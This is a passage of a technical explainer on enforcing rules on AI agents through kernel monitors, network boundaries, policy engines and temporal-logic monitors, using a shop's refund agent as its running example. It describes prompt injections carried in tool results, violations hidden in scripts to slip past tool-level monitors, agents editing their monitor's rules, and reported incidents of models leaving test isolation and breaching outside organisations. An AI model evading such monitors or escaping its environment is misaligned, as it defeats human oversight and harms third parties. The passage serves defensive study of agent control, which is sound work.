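The kernel is the core of the operating system. A program must make a request to the kernel, called a system call, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. A monitor in the kernel can therefore cover a tool's own code and any programs it starts, which a hook can't do. *Kairos* (2026) describes monitors at the tool layer as limited to the actions that an agent declares. The security vendor Sysdig finds about seven processes in the kernel for every action in an agent's log, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*. This is the vendor's own early figure, from an announcement of a product that monitors the kernel.

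The kernel covers more actions than the framework hook but provides much less information about what each one means. At the framework hook, the refund for the coffee grinder arrives as a call to the refund tool with an order number and an amount of $140, so the monitor can apply the shop's refund rules. In the kernel, that refund would look exactly the same as a $1,400 refund on somebody else's order, because each appears only as a process opening a connection to a numeric address on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic.

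Suppose the supplier of the order-lookup tool releases an update that also copies each customer's address to the supplier's own server. The hook still receives the same lookup call, but the kernel receives a request for a second connection, to a destination the tool has never used. A rule on destinations can block that connection.

Joos and Pradel's AgentBouncer combines the two kinds of information. The kernel blocks every outside connection except those to a proxy, which decrypts each web request so the monitor can examine it. The monitor also receives the user's task and the current tool call. A list of 60 rules handles routine system calls, and a language model decides on the rest before the kernel carries them out.

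In a test of 340 attacks against a coding agent, 99.41% succeeded without protection and 10.59% succeeded with AgentBouncer. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks with AgentBouncer as without it. In the example of the tool that tried to delete a system file, AgentBouncer blocked the deletion and let the rest of the tool run. Another defence in the comparison classified the deletion as harmful and killed the process, but only after the file had been deleted.

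### ActPlane

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the kernel to enforce rules about an agent's work, including rules on the order of actions and the movement of data. They began with the instruction files that developers write for coding agents and found 1,361 policies in the files of 64 popular software projects. The kernel could check 607 of these (45%) because they concerned commands, files or network connections. The others mostly depended on the contents of a file or on how the agent should reason and communicate.

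A typical rule requires the agent to run the tests before it commits a change. In ActPlane's rule language, the commit command may run only if the test command has finished successfully since the last change to a source file. A compiler turns the rule into a compact table, and a small program inside the Linux kernel checks the table at each relevant system call. ActPlane uses eBPF, a Linux facility for loading such programs into a running kernel. Its kernel part has about 1,800 lines of C, few enough to review carefully, although it depends on the much larger Linux kernel.

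A rule in ActPlane can have three effects. "Block" refuses the operation. "Kill" ends the process after the operation happens, so it can come too late for an action that completes in one step. "Notify" lets the operation go ahead and sends the agent a reminder. When a language model translated all 607 policies into rules, 66% of the resulting clauses used only "notify", so much of what ActPlane does with ordinary project rules is closer to advice than to enforcement.

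ActPlane tracks data by attaching taint labels to processes, files and network endpoints. A process that reads a file of passwords acquires that file's label and passes it to any program it starts and any file it writes. Any process that later reads one of those files also acquires the label. A rule can then block labelled processes from connecting to outside servers. The kernel stores each set of labels as a 64-bit number, so it can pass them on in a single operation.

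Zheng and colleagues compared ActPlane with other kinds of enforcement on 38 of the rules. For each rule, a language model wrote records of five runs, two that complied and three that broke the rule. One violation used a direct tool call, one hid the action in a script and one hid it in a file that looked harmless. Another agent then continued each run for up to five steps. The researchers counted a violation as resolved if the enforcement caught it and the agent went on to comply.

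| System | Violations resolved, of 114 | Compliant runs handled correctly, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model checking each tool call | 44 | 48 |
| Text patterns on tool calls | 38 | 48 |
| FIDES (data-flow labels on tool calls) | 41 | 52 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 |

The paper's headline result is that ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as the alternatives. The 3.2 figure comes from a comparison with ActPlane's own engine when it refused actions without giving a reason. ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 2.3 times as many violations as the three tool-level filters.

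The version of ActPlane without explanations caught almost as many violations as the full one (75.4% against 77.2%), but agents that received a bare refusal complied in only 31.4% of the cases caught. Agents that received a reason and a suggested remedy complied in 97.7%. However, full ActPlane handled 18 compliant runs wrongly, compared with one for the version without explanations. Zheng and colleagues attribute 17 of the 18 errors to overly broad rules, but mistaken explanations may also have contributed by leading agents to abandon legitimate work.

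The comparison depends heavily on which violations were tested. Two out of three used indirect routes, which account for most of ActPlane's advantage. On direct tool calls, all the systems did about equally well. That mix fits a coding agent, which runs scripts often. A refund agent with six fixed tools has far fewer indirect routes, so the shop should expect a smaller benefit.

ActPlane slowed programs only slightly. With 32 rules loaded, it added 1.9% to the running time of a recorded agent workload and 6.5% to a build of the Linux kernel, which starts many processes and opens many files. With 100 rules, the overhead was at most 8.4%. Agents spend most of their time waiting for the model, so a few extra microseconds per system call hardly matter. The researchers measured this while no rule was firing, so the figures exclude the time an agent spends recovering from a refusal.

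A second test used 361 workplace tasks designed to lead an agent into unsafe actions. The agent behaved unsafely in 106 of them without enforcement, and ActPlane prevented 78 of those. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks where the agent had already been safe. Some of the 28 cases it missed were harmful messages or file contents. In others, the agent changed a database or uploaded a file inside another service, where ActPlane had no hook. Refunds also happen inside another service, the payment company's, so the shop would still need its refund rules at the hook or the gateway.

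### The network boundary

At the network boundary, a firewall or proxy controls which outside systems the agent can contact. A sensible starting point is to block everything except the few destinations the agent needs. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* applies this to Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines. Its rules allow connections only to the gateway, the model supplier and the service that looks up hostnames. The rules have to use hostnames because the numeric addresses of outside services change, but Kubernetes doesn't filter by hostname by default (Red Hat, 2026).

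An agent can still misuse a permitted destination. If the shop allows connections to its email provider, the agent can send a customer's address to anyone with a mailbox. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) therefore recommends a second filter inside the application to restrict, for example, which accounts the agent may contact. Ordinary network proxies can't do this filtering unaided. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) explains that they base decisions mainly on fixed fields in a request's header, while the tool call is in the body.

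Two disclosures in July 2026 show why a system needs this boundary even when the model has clear instructions. OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) then reported that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that the tests used a fictional scenario. They were supposed to run in isolation, but Paganini's *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration left real systems within reach.

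Anthropic found its three incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs in which the models' task was to break into machines, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often a refund agent would contact the wrong system. But they show that describing the targets as fictional didn't keep the models away from real ones. A network that permitted connections only to the test machines would have blocked the connections to real systems regardless of what the models believed.

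### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

The hostile user in Anderson's report was dangerous because he could run programs on the machine that was supposed to control him. An agent that can run commands is in the same position. *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI* (Ableidinger, 2026) notes that an agent on a laptop typically inherits all of its user's access, often including files and in-memory credentials. If the monitor keeps its rules in one of those files, the agent can edit them. It might do so because of a prompt injection, or because the rules prevent it from finishing a task.

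The shop's agent can't do this with its six tools, since none of them writes files or runs code. But if a developer added a tool that ran short programs to analyse sales figures, those programs might run in the same process as the framework hook, and they could then switch it off.

The remedy is to run the monitor with privileges that the tools don't have. ARM runs in a separate process from the model. AgentBouncer's tools run in a different container (an isolated environment with its own files) from the monitor. In ActPlane, a privileged process loads the main rules into the kernel before the agent starts. The agent can add rules for itself and for any agents it creates, but the kernel rejects any change that would weaken an existing rule. This protection fails if an attacker gains control of the kernel or the privilege to load programs into it. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking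 Problem* (2026) proposes moving enforcement outside the agent, but notes that this separation makes a compromise less likely and doesn't rule it out.

Separation protects the monitor's code and rules, but the agent may still influence the facts the monitor relies on. For example, AgentBouncer's language model considers the agent's stated reason for each tool call, which could be misleading if a prompt injection has influenced the agent. For refunds, the shop can avoid this problem by having the monitor get the amount paid from the order database and the approval from the supervisor's system, rather than from the agent.

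## Rules on a single action

The simplest rules depend only on which agent made the pending call, which tool it names and what arguments it carries. In Kaptein and colleagues' notation, they use the agent's identity *A* and the proposed step *s*\*, and ignore the path and the shared state. The same call therefore always gets the same verdict, whatever the agent did earlier. This keeps the compute low and makes the rules easy to audit, but it also means they miss violations spread over several calls.

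### Allow-lists, argument limits and types

An allow-list names the tools that an agent may call. If the shop's agent tries to delete an order, the call fails because none of the six tools on its list deletes anything. But the list permits a refund of any size to anyone. An argument rule restricts the values in a call, for example by setting a maximum refund or requiring the recipient to be the customer on the ticket.

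A type check verifies that each argument is the right kind of value. In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, Amazon Web Services (AWS) generates the types from the tools' descriptions. AWS's *Schema constraints* lists text, whole numbers, decimals and true-or-false values, and every policy must validate against these types. Type checks don't cover units. If the payment tool expects cents and the model sends 40 for a $40 refund, the customer gets 40 cents. A limit of 100 meant as dollars would block every refund above $1.

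### When no rule matches, or two rules conflict

The policy also needs a default verdict for calls that match no rule. Suppose a developer adds a tool that changes delivery addresses and forgets to write a rule for it. If the default is to allow, the agent can use the tool without restrictions. Denying by default blocks the tool until someone writes a rule, which is annoying but makes the missing rule hard to overlook. AgentCore denies by default, so an engine with no policies denies everything, as AWS's *Policy authoring guide* points out.

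Sometimes a rule applies but the monitor can't evaluate it, perhaps because the order database is down. XACML, an older standard for access rules, reports this separately from a denial. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) lists XACML's possible results as permit, deny, not applicable and several kinds of "indeterminate". The distinction helps whoever has to fix the problem, but a refund should probably wait unless the result is "permit".

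Two rules can also conflict. One might permit refunds up to $100 while another forbids refunds to customers under investigation for fraud. Most engines deny the action in such cases. Prohibitions tend to be limits that should hold regardless of what else is permitted, and denying by default in a conflict prevents someone who later adds a permission from accidentally overriding one. The shop can also issue a wrongly denied refund later, but it may never recover one it issued by mistake.

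Cedar, the policy language AWS developed, has this precedence built in, and AWS says the order in which the engine evaluates policies makes no difference. In a system where the first matching rule decides, moving a rule could change who gets a refund. The disadvantage of Cedar's approach is that someone has to edit the prohibition itself to grant an exception, because an added permission can't override it.

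### One refund rule and three calls

Here is a rule for refunds small enough to need no supervisor:

```
record = the order linked to this ticket in the shop's database

allow issue_refund(order_number, amount, currency)
    if  agent = "refund-agent"
    and amount > 0 and amount <= 100
    and currency = record.currency
    and order_number = record.order_number

otherwise deny
```

The monitor finds the record through the ticket. If it used the order number in the call instead, the last condition would always be true, because the monitor would be comparing the number with itself.

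Suppose a customer reports a cracked teapot from order 5521, for which she paid $40.

| Proposed refund | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Order 5521, 40 USD | Allow | Every condition holds |
| Order 5530, 40 USD | Deny | The ticket is linked to order 5521 |
| Order 5521, 95 USD | Allow | Every condition holds, although she paid only $40 |

A prompt injection might produce a call like the second. The third call shows that the rule doesn't compare the refund with the price. Adding the condition `amount <= record.amount_paid` fixes this.

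The rule also doesn't account for currency, which matters for a shop that sells abroad. It compares only the number with 100, so a £95 refund passes even though it is worth more than $100.

### AgentSpec

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is the event that activates the rule, usually a proposed action but sometimes a change in the surroundings or the end of the task. The check is a list of conditions that must all be true for the enforcement to apply. The enforcement can stop the run, ask the user, carry out a predefined action or have the model reconsider. In the paper's example, a bank transfer triggers the rule, and the user must confirm the transfer if the recipient is not a family member.

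AgentSpec's rules describe when to intervene, so an action that triggers no rule goes ahead. A shop using it would need a rule against each thing the agent must not do. The conditions call ordinary Python functions, so a readable line such as `!is_to_family_member` is only as reliable as the function behind it. These functions can receive the path so far, though the published examples mostly examine one action or the current state.

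The first test used RedCode-Exec, a set of 750 instructions to write or run risky code, with 30 in each of 25 categories. Wang and colleagues wrote 25 rules by hand from the descriptions of the risks. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). The paper reports "over 90%", which fits if one excludes two categories where the agent ran code that didn't contain the requested flaw, leaving 333 of 364 (91%). The rules flagged all 26 attempts to crawl a risky website but only 3 of 25 programs in the category for side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak secrets indirectly, for example through timing.

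The researchers then reviewed the 333 flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless. About one in six interruptions was therefore unnecessary, even on instructions chosen to be dangerous. The test included no ordinary programming tasks, so it doesn't measure how often the rules would interrupt legitimate work.

The second test used SafeAgentBench, a set of household tasks for an agent that controls a robot. Without AgentSpec, the agent carried out between 0% and 79% of the hazardous tasks, depending on which of ten hazards they involved. With it, the agent carried out none, but the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, an allow-list applied to an argument, accounted for 96 of the 250 hazardous scenarios. It stopped the agent from pouring liquid onto anything outside a list of objects that may get wet, such as houseplants.

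For the third test, Wang and colleagues enforced traffic rules on Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, in eight scenarios where it had broken the law or failed to finish its journey. These included entering a junction on a red light and driving faster than 30 km/h in fog. They report full compliance. The rules came from an earlier project that had used the same scenarios, so the result mainly shows that the language can express those rules.

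Each check took one to three milliseconds, while runs averaged 10 to 25 seconds, so the checks added little delay. Writing the rules takes more effort. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote them, they caught 87% of the risky code and prevented five of the eight driving violations. One of its rules for the household tasks banned all pouring. For those tasks, the paper reports 95.56% as both the precision (the share of interventions that were justified) and the share of hazards stopped. It also reports a recall of 70.96%. Recall is by definition the share of hazards stopped, so the lower figure is probably the right one.

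### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite default and blocks any tool call that no rule allows. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, which can include numerical limits, lists of values and text patterns. The monitor checks the forbid rules before the allow rules. After blocking a call, it can end the run, ask the user or return an error that explains the refusal. In the experiments, it returned an error.

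The right permissions depend on the task, so a language model writes a policy for each request before the agent reads any outside material. In one example, a user asks the agent to do whatever an email from Alice lists. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The tasks in the email require reading recent messages and posting a summary to the user's own Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools for both. Once the agent looks up the account name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient. If one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, following it would require the email-sending tool, which the policy doesn't allow.

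The attacker might trick the model that writes the policy into adding the tool. To guard against this, Progent compares the policies before and after each update. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all calls that policy *P* allows. The new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, searches for a call that *P*′ allows and *P* doesn't. If one exists, the update counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if it also removes other permissions. The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals.

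Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks in which tool results contain planted instructions. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is scored as reached. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced this rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as it did without Progent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Hand-written rules reduced the attack success rate on ASB to zero.

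The approval step contributed nothing to these headline figures, because the researchers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The low rates therefore depended partly on how well the policy-writing model resisted the planted text. On AgentDojo, a policy written at the start and never updated gave a rate of 2.5%. The rate was zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few decisions to make during a run, but would still have had the burden of approving the first policy for every request.

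The AgentDojo results also support using rules on arguments. One of the other defences tested removed whole tools that the task didn't seem to need, without examining arguments. It let more attacks through than Progent and prevented more legitimate work, because a tool that the task needs may also be the one the attacker wants to use. Progent's absolute benefit was smaller for models that resist injections better. With Claude Sonnet 4, it reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

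*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile tool results may cause an update to loosen those policies. The solver detects such loosening, but someone still has to reject the update.

Progent's precedence rules can surprise a developer who uses several layers of policy. Progent checks organisation-wide rules first and skips the task's rules if an organisation-wide rule explicitly allows the call. If the shop had an organisation-wide rule allowing all refunds up to $100, a forbid rule in the task's policy couldn't stop one. On AgentDojo, the researchers avoided this problem by using organisation-wide permissions only for harmless tools that read information.

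### Cedar and Rego in agent products

Companies already use general policy engines to control what people and programs can do, and several now apply them to agents. AWS made Cedar policies for AgentCore generally available in March 2026. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts each tool request and evaluates it before granting access. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* justifies this check on the grounds that developers should treat the model as an untrusted actor.

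AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which the requirement is that only a user called John may process refunds, and only for $500 or less. The published rule uses the condition `amount < 500`, so the engine would deny a refund of exactly $500. The mistake is harmless here, but it shows that a rule can easily differ from the written requirement, even in official documentation.

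An ordinary Cedar rule in AgentCore can use the caller's identity, the tool, the gateway, the time and the call's inputs. It can't query the shop's order database, so the teapot rule wouldn't work there as written. The developer could add the price paid as another argument to the refund tool, but then the model would supply it and could get it wrong. Checking the refund against the order record inside the refund tool would be safer.

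Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source engine that evaluates rules written in the Rego language. The application sends OPA structured data and receives a decision. Since the developer chooses what to send, the data can include an order record fetched directly from the database. Cedar denies by default and lets denials override permissions, but a Rego policy does either only if its author writes it that way.

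AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, can pass tool calls to OPA through its approval hook. AI SDK's *Policy-Based Tool Approvals* gives three practical reasons for keeping the rules in separate files: colleagues can review them, automated tests can run on them without the agent, and a company that runs OPA as a service can change a rule without re-releasing the application. The identity company Strata applies Rego in its MCP component instead. According to Strata's *OPA Authorization*, this component evaluates every tool call using the agent's identity, the requested resource and other context.

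MCP has no built-in point for evaluating a policy before a call runs, as Microsoft notes in introducing its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, so each product adds its own checkpoint. A common approach may emerge. *Rego Policy Language for OAuth 2.0 Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), still a draft, proposes carrying Rego policies in OAuth, the widely used standard for granting one application limited access to another.

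### Violations that no single call reveals

The shop's agent has to read customer records and send emails, so it can email one customer's delivery address to another using only permitted calls. A rule on the email can restrict the recipient and block text that looks like a card number. But an address is normal in a delivery email, and nothing in the call shows whose record it came from. Forbidding either tool would prevent the leak, but it would also stop the agent from doing most of its work.

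Splitting a refund into smaller ones gets around the limit on amounts, as with the $180 order refunded in three parts of $60. The teapot rule would allow each part, even with the added comparison against the price. It would also allow a fourth, unless the shop's database subtracts earlier refunds from the amount paid. Lowering the limit only increases the number of calls needed to refund the same total.

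Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, address a narrower version of the problem, in which an application changes a call after it is approved or uses one approval twice. Their design ties each approval to the exact final call and lets the application use it only once. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same approval succeeded. The design stops an application from accidentally repeating an approved refund, but if the agent requests a new approval for an identical refund, a rule based only on the call will grant it.

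Progent doesn't cover attacks like the one on the paper-reviewing agent either, because the attacker there stays within the permissions that the task requires.

Rules can address splitting and missing steps if they can take earlier calls into account. In 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to what has already happened in a session. But InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language because Cedar's automated reasoning tools can't analyse those conditions. The shop therefore has a reason to keep its $100 limit as a plain rule on one call, and to use history only where the limit depends on it.

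## Rules on the order of actions

A refund call alone doesn't show whether the agent has verified the customer, so the shop's monitor needs a record of earlier actions. Storing the whole execution path and searching it before each call is mostly unnecessary, because a typical rule depends on only a few facts about the past. It also becomes slow when a path runs to thousands of steps.

### What the monitor stores

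The monitor can keep those facts in a small state and update them as the agent works. For the shop, the updates might look like this:

```
verify_customer succeeds        verified = true
a supervisor approves           approval = (order_number, amount)
the monitor releases a refund   approval = none
issue_refund succeeds           total_refunded = total_refunded + amount
any tool call finishes          steps = steps + 1
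```

After the six steps of the $140 coffee-grinder refund, the state shows a verified customer, no unused approval, $140 refunded and six steps taken. The monitor checks each new call against these values, so the check takes no longer on the five-thousandth step than on the fifth. Kaptein and colleagues recommend the same design. They say that for all eight of their example policies, checking a few values gives the same verdicts as checking the full path. These values include the step count, whether an approval has occurred and the highest sensitivity of the data read so far.

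The monitor should count a verification only after it succeeds, because otherwise a failed attempt would unlock refunds. It should mark an approval as used as soon as it releases the refund. If it waited for the payment service to reply, the model could propose two refunds in one turn, and the monitor would allow both on the same approval.

The shop also has to decide whether to keep a separate state for each agent or for each ticket. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a governance framework that tracks each rule separately for each agent. If one refund agent handled several tickets at once under that scheme, one customer's verification could count for all of them, so the shop should keep a separate state for each ticket. To enforce a rule such as "never refund the same order twice", the monitor also needs a list of refunded orders that it keeps after the ticket closes.

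### A state machine for refunds

Suppose supervisors get tired of reviewing requests from people who turn out not to be customers, so the shop tightens its rule for refunds above $100. The agent must now verify the customer, then obtain approval, then issue the refund.

A finite-state machine can represent this rule. It has a fixed set of states, is in one of them at a time, and moves between them when particular events occur. This one starts in "Unverified":

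| Current state | Successful verification | Approval request | Refund above $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Move to Verified | Block | Block |
| Verified | Stay | Allow; move to Approved if the supervisor agrees | Block |
| Approved | Stay | Allow; stay | Allow; move to Verified |

Other calls, such as reading a ticket, leave the state unchanged. Here are two paths for the coffee grinder:

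| Step | Valid path | State afterwards | Invalid path | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the ticket | Unverified | Read the ticket | Unverified |
| 2 | Look up the order | Unverified | Look up the order | Unverified |
| 3 | Verify the customer | Verified | Verify the customer | Verified |
| 4 | Request approval, which the supervisor grants | Approved | Refund $140: blocked | Verified |
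| 5 | Refund $140 | Verified | | |
| 6 | Email the customer | Verified | | |

On the invalid path, the agent can still request approval and try the refund again.

A successful refund moves the machine back to Verified because each approval covers only one refund. The three states don't record which order or amount the supervisor approved, so the monitor also has to compare the refund with the stored approval.

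MI9 compiles each of its ordering rules into a machine like this one. The time to process an event grows with the number of the agent's active rules, but not with the length of the path. Wang and colleagues usually limit a rule to fewer than ten events in sequence, partly so that people can audit it.

### The same rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for time. In it, the shop's rule takes two lines:

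G(*request* → O *verified*)

G(*refund* → Y(¬*refund* S *approved*))

Each word in italics is true at the steps where that event happens, so *request* is true when the agent requests approval and *approved* is true when a supervisor grants it. *Refund* refers only to refunds above $100. The symbols have these meanings:

- G ("globally"): what follows holds at every step.
- → ("implies"): if the left side is true, the right side must be true too.
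- O ("once"): what follows is true now or was true at some earlier step.
- Y ("yesterday"): what follows was true at the previous step.
- ¬ ("not"): what follows is false.
- S ("since"): the right side was true at some step, and the left side has been true at every step after it.

The first line requires a verification before any approval request. The second requires an approval before each refund, with no other refund between the two. On the invalid path, the refund at step 4 violates the second line because no approval had occurred by step 3.

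A monitor can evaluate these formulas without storing the path. For the "since" part, it keeps one true-or-false value and updates it after each step:

```
unused_approval = approved or (unused_approval and not refund)
```

The same information distinguishes Approved from Verified in the state machine. Some people find the formula easier to write and others prefer the state machine, but the monitor does much the same work either way.

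Neither version checks whose identity the agent verified. An attacker could verify himself and then ask about somebody else's order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* presents Agent-C, whose rules can compare values from different calls. Its "Before" rule has this form, leaving out an optional condition on the later call:

∀*t*: (call at *t* is *P*) ⇒ ∃*t*′ < *t*: (call at *t*′ is *P*′) and φ

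For every call to tool *P*, there must be an earlier call to tool *P*′ that satisfies the condition φ. In one example, *P* looks up an order, *P*′ finds a user by email address, and φ requires that user to own the order.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the path so far. It then uses an SMT solver, the kind of program Progent uses to compare policies, to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, the model has to generate a different call. With open models, Agent-C can discard just the rejected call and resume from there. Commercial suppliers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt to their models.

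On tau-bench, Agent-C raised compliance with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Agent-C rejects any call that would break an encoded rule, so its design nearly guarantees the 100%. A more informative measure is the share of tasks that the agent completed while complying with the policy, which rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. This measure excludes successes that broke the policy, so some of the gain may come from agents reaching the same result by a permitted route.

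The gain was larger for a weaker model. Qwen3-32B completed 25.5% of the retail tasks with no enforcement, 37.4% with the same policies written in AgentSpec, and 53.3% with Agent-C.

### What a monitor can enforce in principle

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only observe a program's steps and stop the program. He modelled such monitors as security automata, which are state machines that receive each step just before the program takes it. If the machine has no transition for that step, it halts the program.

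Security automata can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that a program breaks at an identifiable step and can't repair afterwards. "No refund before approval" is a safety property because a refund without approval breaks it immediately, and a later approval doesn't change that. The monitor can therefore identify the exact call to stop.

"Every refund is eventually confirmed" is different. Suppose confirmation means a notice from the payment service that the money has arrived. The formula is

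G(*refund* → F *confirmed*)

where F ("finally") means that what follows is true now or will be true at some later step. If no notice has come after a week, it could still come tomorrow. No finite path breaks the rule, so the monitor never reaches a step at which it could justify blocking anything. It could rule out unconfirmed refunds only by blocking every refund.

A monitor that observes one run at a time also cannot check rules that compare several runs. For example, Qu and colleagues want the paper-reviewing agent to reach the same decision with and without the planted sentence, but the monitor observes only the run that took place. The shop would have the same problem if it wanted to treat agreeable and extraverted customers equally.

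Halting the program is a drastic response, and most enforcement layers for agents have other options. In 2005, Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker described the edit automaton, a monitor that can halt the program, suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert an action that the program didn't request. In the shop's invalid path, this monitor could suppress the refund and let the agent continue, or it could insert the missing approval request and release the refund if the supervisor agrees.

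A monitor can combine the two powers to hold an action until it can determine whether the action is acceptable. For example, if the agent tries to email a customer that her money has arrived, the monitor can suppress the email and send it only after the payment service confirms the arrival.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed that edit automata can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties. Suppose the shop requires the agent to send a receipt at some point after every refund. A monitor that can send receipts can satisfy this rule itself. It can't satisfy a rule that requires confirmation that the money has arrived, because only the payment service has that information.

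Suppression is also harder with an agent than the theory might suggest, because the model uses the result of each call to choose the next one. If the monitor holds an email, it can accurately report that the email is waiting to be sent. But if it held a refund and reported success, the model would then tell the customer something false.

### Adding a deadline

The shop can make the confirmation rule checkable by adding a time limit:

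G(*refund* → F≤24h *confirmed*)

If no notice has arrived 24 hours after a refund, the shop has broken the rule, and a later notice doesn't change that. The monitor needs a timer to detect this. If it runs only when the agent proposes a call, it could miss the violation, because the agent may have already finished the ticket.

Even with the deadline, the monitor can't prevent the violation by blocking a call, because the violation occurs when time runs out, a day after the refund. The monitor can alert someone, or hold further refunds until a person has investigated.

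MI9 includes a deadline rule for bank transfers. A transfer request moves a state machine from idle to "pending approval", and a manager must approve the transfer within 60 seconds. Otherwise, the state machine may report a violation. The rule prevents an unapproved transfer only if the enforcement layer holds the money while waiting for approval, and the rule as described doesn't specify this.

Messages can also arrive too late for MI9 to put them back in order. According to Wang and colleagues, this can cause missed violations but never false reports. That seems wrong for rules with deadlines. If a manager approves in time, after 50 seconds, but the message takes another 20 seconds to reach the monitor and arrives after the deadline, the machine would report a violation that never happened.

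Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios and report that it detected 99.8% of violations. Two combinations of existing monitoring tools with Open Policy Agent detected 94.0% and 68.5%. MI9 blocked only 57.8% of attempted violations, and the other two systems blocked 11.6% and 2.0%. These figures are weak evidence for state machines in particular, because they cover all six parts of the framework together and because Gemini models generated the scenarios and logs and then judged the results.

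The end of a run can also act as a deadline. Agent-C's "After" rule can require, for example, that the agent close every file it opens. The monitor can't report a violation when the agent opens a file, because the agent may close it later. When the model tries to finish, the solver checks for missing required calls, and the run ends in an error state if there are any. Agent-C's formal guarantee for complete runs covers only those that end without this error, so Agent-C detects an unclosed file but doesn't ensure that the agent closes it.

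*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor whose policies are logical rules about past events. Its policy language has no built-in temporal operators, so rate limits and deadlines currently require the policy's writer to track timestamps by hand. The paper suggests adding such operators.

### Two agents and one daily limit

A rule that several agents share can fail even when every check is correct. Suppose the shop allows its agents to refund $500 a day in total, and they have already refunded $400. Two agents each propose an $80 refund at almost the same moment:

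| Moment | Agent A | Agent B | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor reads $400 | | $400 |
| 2 | | Monitor reads $400 | $400 |
| 3 | 400 + 80 = 480, so it allows the refund | | $400 |
| 4 | | 400 + 80 = 480, so it allows the refund | $400 |
| 5 | Refund succeeds | | $480 |
| 6 | | Refund succeeds | $560 |

Both refunds pass, and the total ends up $60 over the limit. Programmers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on which operation happens first. The $400 total was correct each time the monitor read it, so fresher data wouldn't have helped.

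The remedy is to check the limit and reserve the money in one atomic operation, which means that no other operation can come between the two parts. In a database, it might look like this:

```
UPDATE refund_limit
SET    committed = committed + 80
WHERE  day = CURRENT_DATE
AND    committed + 80 <= 500
```

The `committed` column includes both completed refunds and reservations. The database processes competing updates to the same row one after another. Agent A's update raises the total from $400 to $480. Agent B's update would then raise it to $560, which is over the $500 limit, so the database changes nothing and the monitor blocks the refund.

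If agent A's payment then fails, the monitor releases the $80 reserved for it so that another refund can use the money. If the payment service doesn't reply, the monitor should keep the reservation until it confirms whether the payment went through, because the money may already have been sent. Agent B's refund may therefore fail even though agent A never spends the $80. That is annoying for the customer, but agent B can try again later.

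FORGE delays each verdict until its monitor has received every earlier event that may have influenced the action. This prevents decisions based on an outdated history, but it wouldn't stop the two refunds from totaling $560, because neither influenced the other. Palumbo and colleagues warn that FORGE may decide from an incomplete record when one function starts several tasks at once.

A single agent can cause the same problem by proposing several calls in one turn. When Palumbo and colleagues ran tau2-bench, about a third of the airline turns with tool calls and a fifth of the retail ones contained more than one call, although the benchmark's policy allows only one at a time. Many of these calls may have been lookups, which can safely run together, but the shop shouldn't assume that its agent will issue refunds one by one.

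### Approvals and scans in FORGE

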